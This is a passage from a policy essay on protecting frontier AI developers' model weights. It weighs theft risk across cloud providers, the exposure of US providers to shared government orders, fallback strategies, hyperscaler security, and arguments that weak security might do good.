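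The average loss in every row is 5% of the developer's capacity per year. Adding providers replaces a rare total loss with more frequent partial losses, which is worthwhile only if losing everything would do disproportionate damage.

The rates are assumptions. Oliver Habryka guessed that there was a 6% yearly chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would try to steal a rival's weights, or about 2% each. But he was estimating attempts ordered by management, whereas the 2% here is for successful thefts by anyone. Providers also differ, and in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he was not confident. If a developer using one provider with a 2% risk adds another with a 4% risk, its chance of theft rises to 5.9%, about the same as if it had added two providers with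 a 2% risk each.

If a theft costs the developer $20 billion, as in the earlier example, going from one provider to three adds about $780 million a year in expected losses from theft and cuts the chance of losing most capacity by 4.3 percentage points. The change is therefore worthwhile only if losing most capacity would cost more than about $18 billion. If a theft would also do $200 billion of harm to other people, that threshold rises to about $200 billion.

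That test is hard to pass for training. In the same example, a 180-day delay cost $2 billion, so the 61-day delay that follows a cut-off when a copy is saved outside every day would cost about $0.7 billion. A business that serves customers has more to lose. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $11 billion of revenue in 60 days, and some customers would never return. The case for using several providers is therefore much stronger for inference than for training.

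### When one government can reach every provider

The fall from 5% to 0.7% holds only if the providers would cut the developer off for unrelated reasons. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all American, so one sanctions order or export control could force all four to cut it off on the same day.

The next table keeps the risk at 5% for each provider but varies how much of that risk comes from orders that would reach all three at once.

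| Part of each provider's 5% that comes from shared orders | Chance of losing most capacity, three providers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 2.5 points | 2.7% |
| 4 points | 4.0% |
| All 5 points | 5.0% |

In the last row, the developer nearly triples its risk of theft and gains nothing. A US developer worried mainly about its own government is close to that position if all its providers are American.

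Sites abroad protect a developer from US government orders only if they have different owners. Anthropic has shown interest in up to 5 gigawatts of data centres in the Australian state of New South Wales. Olivia Shen of the USSC, an Australian research centre, said it made sense for the company to spread its computing beyond the United States, given uncertain regulation and local opposition there. That could protect Anthropic if it were refused a building permit in Texas. But Amazon would still have to obey a US order at a data centre it owned in Sydney.

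An Australian company with no US government business could have ignored Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, but it would not protect Anthropic from an order directed at Anthropic itself. Before paying for a second provider, the developer should list the orders it fears and check which of them would leave the new provider able to serve it.

### Keeping the newest weights with one provider

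A developer can get much of the benefit of using several providers without giving each of them its most valuable model. It can train the newest model with one provider and use the others for older models, data preparation and less sensitive experiments. One of the others can also store an encrypted checkpoint without having access to the key.

If the first provider cuts the developer off, the developer interrupts the less important work and sends the key to the second provider. The developer has a 5% chance of needing to do this in a year, and the second provider then adds at most a 2% risk of theft. The total risk to the newest weights is about 2.1%, compared with 5.9% if all three providers held them in usable form.

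The fallback works only if the training software runs on the second provider's chips. Anthropic uses four families of chips and has built software to distribute work among them, which it says took "years of significant investment". OpenAI is also developing software to run its AI on chips from different providers, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. A smaller developer may be better off choosing two providers with the same chips.

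Reinforcement learning can undermine the separation without anyone noticing, because much of the work looks like ordinary inference and engineers may send it wherever chips are free. The machines that run it then hold the newest weights. The developer should also keep its most valuable code with the newest model.

Once a model is on sale, customers may want it on several clouds, which would increase the number of copies again. By then the developer may be training a better model, so a theft would do less damage than a few months earlier. But the theft would still matter if the released model could help someone build a weapon.

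### Whether hyperscalers are safer than a developer's own site

A common argument for renting is that hyperscalers secure their machines better than any developer could. They have defended large networks for decades, and some design their own chips and security hardware. Anthropic, by contrast, was founded in 2021. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were still far below that.

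The advantage can be large. Suppose that weaknesses in a developer's own software carry a 1.5% yearly risk of theft wherever it trains. A hyperscaler's building and staff might add 0.5 percentage points, for a total of about 2%. If the developer's own first data centre added 3 points instead, the total would be about 4.5%. Leaving the hyperscaler would then more than double the developer's risk, even though it would gain control.

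But hyperscalers' security records are not good enough to decide the question. Thiergart pointed out that most people regard Google as a leader in security, yet Ding still took its files. Hackers got into government email with a key Microsoft had lost, and Microsoft never found out how they obtained it. A hyperscaler's security skill also doesn't protect customers from its own management, which controls the defences.

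A provider's size is becoming a weaker reason for the largest developers to rent, because they spend enough on computing to absorb the cost of security themselves. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a security programme costing $500 million a year would add about 1.3% to its spending. The same programme would add 50% for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing.

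The argument is right for small developers and for any developer that hasn't yet hired people who have run secure data centres. They should rent from a hyperscaler and use its isolation hardware, with keys they hold themselves. A large developer can hire such people, and should test its new site with harmless files before moving any weights there.

### Whether weak security could do some good

Some people doubt that better security at AI companies is good for the world. Habryka, who thoroughly criticised Anthropic's security, wrote that he didn't know whether Anthropic having good security was good or bad.

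One reason for doubt is that theft makes winning a race less valuable. If rivals can copy a model soon after a developer finishes it, the developer has less reason to spend billions on being first and might take more time over safety. Another reason is that strong security lets a company build something dangerous in private. Leaks could show outsiders what the company has made and prevent the company from becoming too powerful.

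The risk of theft would be a weak deterrent at any rate a developer might tolerate. A 5.9% yearly chance of theft removes at most 5.9% of the expected value of being first that year. The risk would discourage a company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars only if theft were likely, and dangerous models would then regularly reach the people most willing to misuse them.

Theft could also speed up a race between AI developers. A developer with a twelve-month lead can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be ahead. If a rival steals its model, the developer loses that lead and may release its next model sooner to get ahead again.

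Theft is a poor substitute for outside inspection, because an intelligence service that found a hidden danger in a stolen model would have little reason to tell the public and might prefer to exploit it. Poor security also makes tampering easier. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow steeply as AI takes over more AI research, even between countries whose models are equally good. If someone has altered a model during training, outside inspectors can't tell whether its developer caused the faults they find.

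The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Good security would help a company or government keep a much better model entirely to itself, which might give it power over everyone else. Outsiders need a way to learn what such a model can do. A developer can provide this without weakening security by letting independent testers examine the model inside the protected cluster and publish their findings, without giving them a copy of the weights.
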